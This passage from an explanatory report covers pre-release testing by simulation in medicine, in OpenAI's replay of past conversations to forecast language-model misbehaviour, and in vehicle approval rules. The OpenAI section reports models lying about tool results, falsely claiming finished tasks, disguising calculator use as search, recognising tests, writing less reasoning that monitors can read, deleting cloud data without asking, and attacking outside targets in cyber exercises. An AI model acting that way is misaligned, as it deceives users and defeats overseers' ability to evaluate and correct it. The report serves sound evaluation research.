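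The researchers had used the same silent trial to find the fault, so the 0.84 is not an independent result. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 new images. The AUC was 0.92 with images alone and 0.91 when age and side were added. The image-only model found 99 per cent of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 52 per cent of the others. At these rates, about four in five of the kidneys it flagged would not have needed surgery. The obstructed kidneys came from only 28 children, many of whom had several images, so the 99 per cent is less certain than the number of images suggests.

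In the trial, Kwong and colleagues also found that a prediction took less than a minute. The model detected over 90 per cent of obstructed kidneys for both sexes and for each of the three main makes of ultrasound machine.

Hospitals have no agreed method for such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review, led by the university, that found huge differences in how researchers run them and what they measure. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), also found that silent evaluation is useful but not yet standardised. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) gives more specific guidance. It calls for checks for bias between groups of patients, and for documented tests on difficult inputs such as images distorted by metal implants, before clinicians see any output.

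McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue for evaluating a model locally. Results for Epic's second version support this, since the right threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems. The kidney model's silent trials covered one hospital, so another hospital with different file formats could encounter a new fault.

### Whether anyone acts on the prediction

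In a silent trial, clinicians do not see the model's predictions, so they cannot react to them. Suppose a model correctly predicts sepsis in 60 of 100 cases, and the recorded times show that clinicians had already begun to treat 40 of those patients. The other 20 might benefit from an alert. If clinicians respond to only half of the alerts because they are tired of false alarms, ten patients get treatment sooner, and some of those ten would have recovered anyway. Researchers can learn from the silent trial that the model identified 20 patients whom clinicians had not yet begun to treat, but not how many alerts would have led to earlier treatment or how many lives that would have saved.

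*DEPLOYR* therefore treats a model's effect on patients as the final test. One way to estimate that effect is to compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If clinicians see alerts for scores of 30 and above, patients with scores of 29 and 31 are probably about equally ill, but only those with a score of 31 trigger an alert. A clear difference in outcomes between the two groups would be evidence that the alert affects patients near the threshold, though not that it affects others.

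A randomised trial covers all patients but costs much more. *AI as an intervention* recommends preparing for one with silent trials and off-policy evaluation, the reweighting method described for driving. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how well the second version of Epic's model predicts sepsis but not whether it reduces deaths, and they call for further research on whether it does.

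## An unreleased language model run on past conversations

A hospital may need months of a silent trial to see how a model performs on current patients, but the developer of a chat service already holds millions of recent conversations on which to test a new model. After release, the developer can measure the same behaviour in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI ran new language models on conversations that users had held with older ones, forecast how often each new model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

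Developers usually test safety with prompts chosen to be difficult. These tests show how a model responds to hard requests, but not how often users will send such requests. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5 per cent of the difficult prompts. If one real message in 10,000 resembles those prompts, the model will give a harmful answer about once in 200,000 messages, but if one in 100 does, the rate will be about once in 2,000.

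### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model. They delete everything after the chosen message in each conversation. The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, another language model, the grader, marks the replies that show it. The researchers keep the grader's instructions fixed and use the share of marked replies as the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

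The forecast is r(X) ≈ r(X→Y), where r(X) is the real rate once model X is in use and r(X→Y) is the rate when X answers messages from model Y's conversations. Williams and colleagues express the error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 per 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of two if the real rate is 10 per 100,000.

Because the same grader produces both rates, comparing them cannot reveal the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast can still match the rate measured after release perfectly. For several kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A new model that wrote down less of its reasoning could get lower rates in both measurements without behaving better.

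### Four releases and three forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the study tested forecasts for the other three releases.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and left out conversations that came from business accounts or OpenAI's coding tool, or that had a file attached. The results therefore cover only part of what people do with these models.

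The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about a tool's results and claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers calculated the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use this second set.

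### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers nine categories of disallowed content, so three releases give 27 comparisons.

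In 13 of the 27, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 per cent). Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84 per cent of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

Thirteen cases is a small sample. The two methods differed in five of them, and the simulation was right in all five, but a split this one-sided would occur about once in 16 comparisons even if the methods were equally good. Three of the five cases concern extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any difficult prompt. The method using those prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time.

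The simulation had an advantage in predicting the direction of change because it compared two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new, and a fault that halves both leaves the direction unchanged. Forecasting the rate itself is harder because the same fault would halve the forecast.

### Repeating the old rate

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to reach here, because the rates run from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies and behaviours that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

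The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation came closer than the old rate in the first four and did worse in the last four.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
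| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For their formal test, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty. If a behaviour occurs in K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, then

penalty = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) ÷ N

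A lower penalty means the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher than that of the old rates. If the two forecasts were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better overall than assuming no change.

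A few common behaviours determine this average. The simulation's largest gain was on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. Its loss on fabricated facts was about as large.

In the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight. It did so in three of the other nine. But choosing categories this way handicaps the old rates, since each must be wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post for a general audience, reports the comparison with the old rates only for categories that changed this much.

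A formula fitted to earlier releases can also forecast the rate from the difficult prompts. The simulation's forecast was closer than this one in six of nine categories, and its average penalty was lower by a margin that would arise by chance only about one time in 20. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the prompt-based forecast after seeing the results. The forecasts they had registered before the release did not clearly beat either the prompts or the old rates.

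### A behaviour forecast 21 times too rare

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a sixfold drop from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

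To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on messages from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) ÷ r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first factor is the effect of the input mix, because the model and the test set-up are the same in both rates and only the conversations differ. The second is the effect of the environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same and only the test set-up differs from the real service.

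Errors from the test set-up and the input mix can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate of misbehavior is 20 per 100,000. In the test set-up, the model misbehaves at a rate of 5 per 100,000 on its own conversations and 10 per 100,000 on the older ones. The test set-up cuts the rate to a quarter and the older conversations double it, so the forecast is half the real rate. A developer who saw only this twofold error would underestimate the fourfold error from the test set-up.

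The environment accounted for much of the error, and its share was larger among the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore have made the rate too low by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test ran the model on different software from the real service, which they have since corrected. Like the file format that disabled the kidney model, such a fault can spoil a test even when the inputs are representative.

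Using the latest conversations may also improve the input mix. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

### One reply from each conversation

A replayed conversation can test only one new reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. A recorded drive is valid only up to the first braking request for the same reason. If the new model refuses a request that the old one granted, a real user might rephrase it, give up or argue, and the recording contains none of these reactions.

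The earlier replies also come from the old model. Suppose a new model flatters users a little more in every reply, and after ten such replies some users begin to treat it as their only friend. The replay would miss this harm because it puts one flattering reply after nine ordinary ones.

The error split gives some idea of how much user adaptation mattered for GPT-5.4. Its real conversations contain its own earlier replies and the users' responses to them, so the difference between those conversations and the older ones includes the effect of users adapting. The combined effect of this and every other change in the input mix was at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and users may adapt more when a new model behaves very differently.

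### Tools that depend on the outside world

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it replies. Their results depend on files, websites and other services, which will have changed by the time of the replay. An unreleased model acting on live systems could also delete data or leak secrets, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model produce the results of the commands instead. They gave it the original conversation, so that a repeated command could return the original result, including failures such as a lost connection. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up the results of similar commands, and use read-only access to network services. This makes the test a closed-loop simulation that starts from a recording.

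The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The judge, GPT-5.4, read the start of a task followed by two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one. It chose the simulated continuation 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material, and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all of it. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

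A judge that guessed at random would also score 50 per cent, but this one had identified the cruder simulation in 88 per cent of cases. The result still depends on the judge. OpenAI repeated the test for later models and published the results in their system cards, the reports that accompany its releases. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, simulated continuations won 42 per cent of the time in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 42.6 per cent in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so this judge could sometimes tell them from real ones.

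A simulation can also look realistic without producing the right rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 reran its own coding tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the rates were only just within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation is probably weakest when a new model takes a very different route from the original, because the recorded results are then less useful.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

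A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Williams and colleagues gave finished conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as evaluations. For six types of ordinary evaluation, the figure was 98.9 to 100 per cent. In its reasoning, it mostly mentioned obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to write a file called solution.py.

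The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for signs that it was considering how it would be graded or monitored. These signs appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 0.84 to 76 per cent of samples from the ordinary evaluations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Replayed coding tasks gave a less reassuring result for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to the Astra system card, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is imperfect because several models produced it. The card also reports that reasoning about grading and monitoring, a broader measure, occurred at almost identical rates in real and simulated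 traffic. But the news outlet Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so it may recognise tests more often than the measured rate suggests.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for allowing publication. The team replayed 100,000 conversations for each of three models.

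Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in a category 63.9 per cent of the time, which is too unreliable for a decision about any single behaviour. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could easily correspond to a real rate of 1 or 100. The errors were far larger for six categories involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. The WildChat conversations offer few opportunities for such behaviour because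 about two-thirds have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader no longer had access to any doubt about the answer expressed in the chain of thought.

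WildChat also lets researchers compare models from different companies on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in an analysis with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with a second judge, o3, but it is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri doesn't show that either ranking matches real use, because nobody compared the other companies' models with those companies' own private conversations.

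### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding no cases in 200,000 replies rules out only rates above about one in 67,000, by the zero-failure limit used for recorded drives.

For a popular service, much lower rates still matter. If a model causes serious harm once in ten million replies and writes a billion replies a day, it causes serious harm about 100 times a day. A replay of a million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of containing even one case. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the rates for this oversampling, but they have not yet done so.

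Applied to simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, the audit for unlisted behaviours would have found calculator hacking before release, although the researchers established this only afterwards. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assume the audit finds anything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit finds calculator hacking, which was common in GPT-5.1.

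Old conversations also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do. If the new model can make purchases and the old one couldn't, users will rarely have asked the old one to buy anything. Replaying more of those conversations adds little information about how the new model will spend people's money.

Some dangerous situations do not arise in ordinary use. In replays of employees' coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged a serious action by Astra in about one case in 1,600. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the Astra system card, Astra took malicious action against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated runs. The coding tasks could not have revealed this behaviour unless they included similar situations. Astra often considered that its surroundings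 might be simulated, so the rate in these exercises may not carry over to real systems either.

### Later releases and outside checks

OpenAI had used early forms of the method before publishing the study. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, calls it experimental and warns of significant biases in some estimates. The GPT-5.6 card, from July, treats it as better validated and forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, one for each model. It predicts about 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content and about 40 per cent fewer unsafe replies on mental health. These were the only two changes in disallowed content that passed a statistical test, but the test was so lenient that ten categories with no real change would produce about one apparent change on average.

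The GPT-5.6 card also compares replay results with real use. In replays of staff coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This supports the forecast, though some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them more representative than tasks from GPT-5.5 alone would have been.

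OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks to test Astra. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were independent, chance does not explain the gap. Part of it might arise because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, since it relies on the chain of thought and OpenAI found that Astra's reveals less about its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could detect many severe actions from the action alone. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that Astra deletes data less often than that it quietly deceives less often.

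OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the graders, and holds the private conversations needed to repeat the main experiment. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the results from outside the company but does not test them. It reports the 92 and 54 per cent figures but omits the comparison with the previous model's rates.

Publishing forecasts before a release at least lets readers compare them with the real rates later, if the method stays the same. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promised to prioritise such checks for future releases.

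## Approval rules for virtual test evidence on automated vehicles

To sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union, a manufacturer must convince a public authority that its simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports, whereas OpenAI decides for itself how to simulate a new model's release and which forecasts to publish. The EU has had rules since 2022 for the documented check of a vehicle simulation, called a credibility assessment, and a similar UN regulation is close to taking effect. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, has accepted some simulated results since January 2026.

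### Physical tests the EU still requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets conditions for approving the automated driving systems of vehicles that need no driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Simulation can be part of the evidence for approval, but not all of it. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests with the real vehicle, and may omit only tests for situations that the vehicle isn't designed to encounter.

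On a test track, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes, follow a car that brakes hard, and avoid stationary cars, pedestrians crossing at 5 km/h and cyclists crossing at 15 km/h. On the road, it must handle junctions, roundabouts, speed limits and roadworks. In the test for ghost braking, the hazard that worried SMIRK's developers, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder to tune a vehicle to the test.

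Such tests can reveal gross faults, but there are too few to establish a low failure rate. If a vehicle drives over 30 different manhole lids without braking, the 3/n limit rules out only a failure rate above about one in ten. For conditions within the operational design domain that nobody tests physically, the manufacturer still has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle is under safe control. Simulation is often the only practical way to produce the evidence for this, so its accuracy matters even though it isn't sufficient for approval by itself.

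The manufacturer assesses its own simulation and describes the result in a "simulation handbook". The authority must examine this handbook and may also run physical tests to check the complete toolchain, meaning the linked programs that simulate the road, sensors and vehicle. The regulation's definitions cover both closed-loop simulation and open-loop tests against recorded traffic, so the assessment also applies to tests that replay recordings.

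The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect in March 2026, prepares for unlimited production of self-parking cars, which were previously limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. These cars may drive themselves at no more than 30 km/h and must pass extra tests, such as stopping for a small object just behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the smallest road user the car can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. The amendment left the credibility rules unchanged.

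### The UN regulation in late 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for its first rules on fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, expected to be number 185, was still legally a draft at the end of 2026, although many announcements said it had been adopted. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement disagree, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force, in about 30 January 2027 at the earliest.

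Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative explained in March that the draft relies more on this system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session reports published with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

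An assessor will also run confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios based on the vehicle, its operational design domain and its safety case. According to the European Commission's working paper *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), these tests may be virtual if they stay within what the toolchain can do. The draft appears looser here than the EU rule, which requires the authority to see the real vehicle drive. Manufacturers must still run physical tests themselves, at least under the companion text for countries in a separate agreement, UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which requires virtual, track and real-world testing together.

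How strict the UN rules are will depend partly on a guidance document that experts were still revising in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

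### Random spot checks at Euro NCAP

Carmakers don't need a Euro NCAP rating to sell a car, but a poor one is bad publicity. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) lets them use simulation to predict how a car will perform across a grid of test conditions, such as several speeds combined with several positions of a crossing pedestrian. The carmaker first compares its simulation with its own physical tests and then submits its predictions. After receiving them, Euro NCAP picks cells of the grid at random and tests the real car in them.

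Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for a group of scenarios if fewer than 75 per cent of these physical tests in that group agree with it. The carmaker may be able to simulate again. Because the cells to be checked are chosen after the carmaker submits its predictions, it cannot perfect only those cells. For crash tests with dummies, Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing* likewise requires the simulated results at least two weeks before the physical tests.

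The 75 per cent rule is lenient when the number of spot checks is small. If Euro NCAP tests eight cells, six must agree. A simulation that is accurate in only 60 per cent of all cells would still pass about 32 per cent of the time, while one accurate in 90 per cent would pass about 96 per cent of the time.

A second weakness is that Euro NCAP compares only the shape of the braking curve in the extended range, which covers a wider set of conditions. Its software first shifts the simulated curve in time so that both cars start braking at the same moment. A simulated car that brakes half a second too early can therefore still match, although a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. In the standard range, separate limits on braking time should catch this error. Euro NCAP marks the limits as provisional until it has more data.

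### A credibility assessment for one braking test

To illustrate the EU's requirements, suppose a carmaker wants to simulate how far one of its cars travels after the software requests full braking. It plans to use the results to decide whether the car, travelling at 20 to 50 km/h on dry asphalt, would stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. The figures below are invented, except for the tolerance.

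The assessment starts with this intended use. The carmaker must describe the whole toolchain, explain how the results will support the safety claim, and consider how badly people could be hurt if those results are wrong. It must also document the training of the people who run the simulation, store each version of the toolchain used for approval, and be able to trace every result to its version. If the simulation includes randomness, the carmaker must be able to repeat a run exactly. The golf cart's simulator would have failed that requirement because its processing times varied.

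Next, before comparing any results, the carmaker sets the accuracy needed. It adopts Euro NCAP's provisional tolerance of one metre for the distance left between car and obstacle. The EU rule also requires a justification for this choice, because a one-metre error can be harmful. A car that brakes at 8.7 metres per second squared and needs one metre more than it has will hit the obstacle at √(2 × 8.7 × 1), or 4.2 metres per second (15 km/h). The tolerance suits situations in which the simulated car stops well short of the obstacle, but not those in which it barely stops in time.

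The engineers then check the code against a case with a known answer. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 9 metres per second squared, Weng and Yun's formula gives a stopping distance of 13.5 metres from 50 km/h. A program that updates the car's position every tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, gives about 14.2 metres, which is 70 centimetres too long. Steps of a hundredth of a second reduce the error to 7 centimetres, so the engineers choose the shorter step.

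Varying each setting shows which ones matter. At 50 km/h, reducing the braking deceleration by 0.3 metres per second squared adds 37 centimetres to the stopping distance, and lengthening the braking delay by 0.02 seconds adds 28. Both settings therefore need careful measurement on the real car.

Now the carmaker compares the simulation with the track. The measured distances are averages of five runs.

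| Speed | Simulated distance | Measured distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 3.0 m | 0.2 m |
| 30 km/h | 5.5 m | 5.8 m | 0.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 9.1 m | 9.5 m | 0.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 13.5 m | 14.1 m | 0.6 m |

All four differences are within a metre, but they have the same sign and grow with speed, so the simulated brakes are slightly too effective. If the engineers had kept the coarse time step, the program would have given 14.2 metres at 50 km/h and matched the track almost exactly, because its two errors nearly cancel. Checking the code before comparing its results with the track exposes this kind of coincidence.

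The measurements are uncertain too. If the five runs at 50 km/h have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 0.97 metres, just inside the tolerance. With three runs and the same spread, the upper end would be about 1.3 metres, and the carmaker could not claim to have met its own limit. The EU rule calls for manufacturers to separate variation that they can only estimate, such as small differences in grip from run to run, from errors that they could remove with better knowledge. The weak point here is a removable error, because setting the simulated brakes to the values measured on the track would eliminate most of the difference. The carmaker would then need new runs to test the corrected simulation.

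Manufacturers also have to add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty. In this example, a simulated stop with less than a metre to spare should not count as an avoided collision.

The simulation predicts this car's stopping distance to within a metre on dry asphalt between 20 and 50 km/h. This result also covers 35 km/h, which was not tested, because braking distance changes smoothly with speed. At 80 km/h, the same small errors in braking and delay would add up to about 1.4 metres, which exceeds the one-metre tolerance. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car would need about 22 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The simulation can calculate that distance, but nobody has checked it against measurements on a wet track. Worn tyres or a heavy load would also need their own tests.

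The EU rule is a little inconsistent about the limits on using a simulation tool. It requires the assessment to define the envelope in which a manufacturer may use the tool, but the validation scenarios should also be sufficient for the toolchain to perform the same way outside those scenarios. That is reasonable if the scenarios left out a speed such as 35 km/h, but much less so if they left out wet roads.

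### Simulated images need a different comparison

None of the braking runs tested whether the car would detect the obstacle. The software had already requested full braking when measurement began, so the quality of a learned detector could not affect the results in the table. Euro NCAP's protocol similarly lets carmakers assume "perfect perception", meaning that the simulated car has fully reliable information about every object in its sensors' idealised field of view. The physical spot checks use the real detector, but only with standard test targets in the chosen cells.

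To support a claim about the detector, the carmaker would have to film a series of approaches on the track, recreate each one in the simulator, and run the same detector on both sets of images. It could then compare the distances at which the detector first finds the pedestrian. Suppose the distance is 40 metres in the simulator and 34 metres on the track. At 50 km/h, the detector would give 0.43 seconds less warning on the track than in the simulator. This six-metre difference is ten times the 0.6-metre error in the brakes.

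Agreement in these pairs would still carry over to new cases less well than agreement on braking. Stopping distance depends on a few quantities, so results at 30 and 40 km/h are a good guide to the result at 35. A detector's output depends on thousands of pixels and can change between two almost identical photographs, as Cidon and colleagues found. A carmaker that has checked the simulator on a grey coat and a black coat therefore can't assume that it is right about a striped one. SMIRK's safety case avoids this problem only because SMIRK is never used outside its simulator.

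A list of visual differences between real and simulated images also doesn't show how each difference affects the driving system. Lambertenghi and colleagues mark four differences in one pair of pictures: the image's general appearance, a vehicle's shape, the road markings and a road user's appearance. They stress that the effect of each on the driving system needs a separate investigation. Some differences that are obvious to a person may not matter to the detector, while some that a person would miss may affect it.

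### Which parts have to be real

The same mapping, published in October 2026, roughly indicates how often researchers do that work. Lambertenghi and colleagues started from 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Of these, 76 per cent try to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic, and 94 per cent report a procedure for measuring the gap or validating their method.

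The 94 per cent offers limited reassurance because a procedure may cover only one stage of the test. For example, a team that makes simulated images look more like photographs may measure only the resemblance, without checking whether the car brakes at the same moment as it would with real images. The mapping groups measures into families covering sensor data correspondence, driving-system behaviour, vehicle motion and the safety of the outcome. Only 61 of the 235 studies, about 26 per cent, use measures from more than one family. Even those 61 don't necessarily show that a difference in the images caused a difference in the test result.

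Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that researchers must judge realism against the specific claim being tested. They describe each experiment by six components, any of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and brakes, and its computer and software. Testing the claim about stopping distance required real brakes and tyres, and the scenery hardly mattered, whereas testing a claim about detection requires real camera images and the brakes are irrelevant.

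Adding real parts to a test doesn't automatically make the evidence stronger, and the mapping isn't based on the assumption that it does. For example, the steering network tested by Stocco and his co-workers failed even in a real car when it was given simulated camera images.

### When two simulators disagree

A carmaker with no physical test result for a scenario might run it in a second simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system and also differed from reality. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) try to predict such disagreements, using more than 27,000 test runs across two driving systems, three kinds of scenario and four simulators.

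Sorokin and colleagues test emergency braking for a pedestrian who crosses the road, among other scenarios. The detailed simulator, CARLA, generates LiDAR data and computes the forces on the car. The simple simulator gives the software the true position of every obstacle and moves the car by a basic geometric rule. It runs 1.8 times as fast. The same scenario can end in a collision in one simulator but not in the other. Sorokin and colleagues consider it worse for the simple simulator to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm.

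One method first runs a sample of scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, then trains a program to predict from the settings, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, whether the two will agree. New scenarios go to the fast simulator only if the program predicts agreement. In the same testing time, this found on average 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, and all of them were confirmed in the detailed simulator. Choosing between the simulators at random did not give the same benefit, so the settings must partly predict where the simulators disagree. A simple simulator can therefore have its own envelope, a range of settings in which its results match those of a better one.

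But "confirmed" here means confirmed in another simulation. Two simulators may agree because both slightly overestimate braking performance, an error that only a track test would reveal. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one simulator is wrong. The EU rule applies this by suggesting that manufacturers compare different modelling approaches to estimate the uncertainty that comes from a model's structure.

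### Who verifies the manufacturer's figures

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, June 2026) criticises five frameworks for assessing simulations, including the EU rule and a NASA standard. It objects that credibility rests on self-reported information, which others have few ways to verify. This is a particular problem when a supplier delivers a model whose inner workings the carmaker can't see. Barbedienne, Lanugue and their colleagues work at Renault, Stellantis, suppliers and the French research institute IRT SystemX, which published one of the five frameworks.

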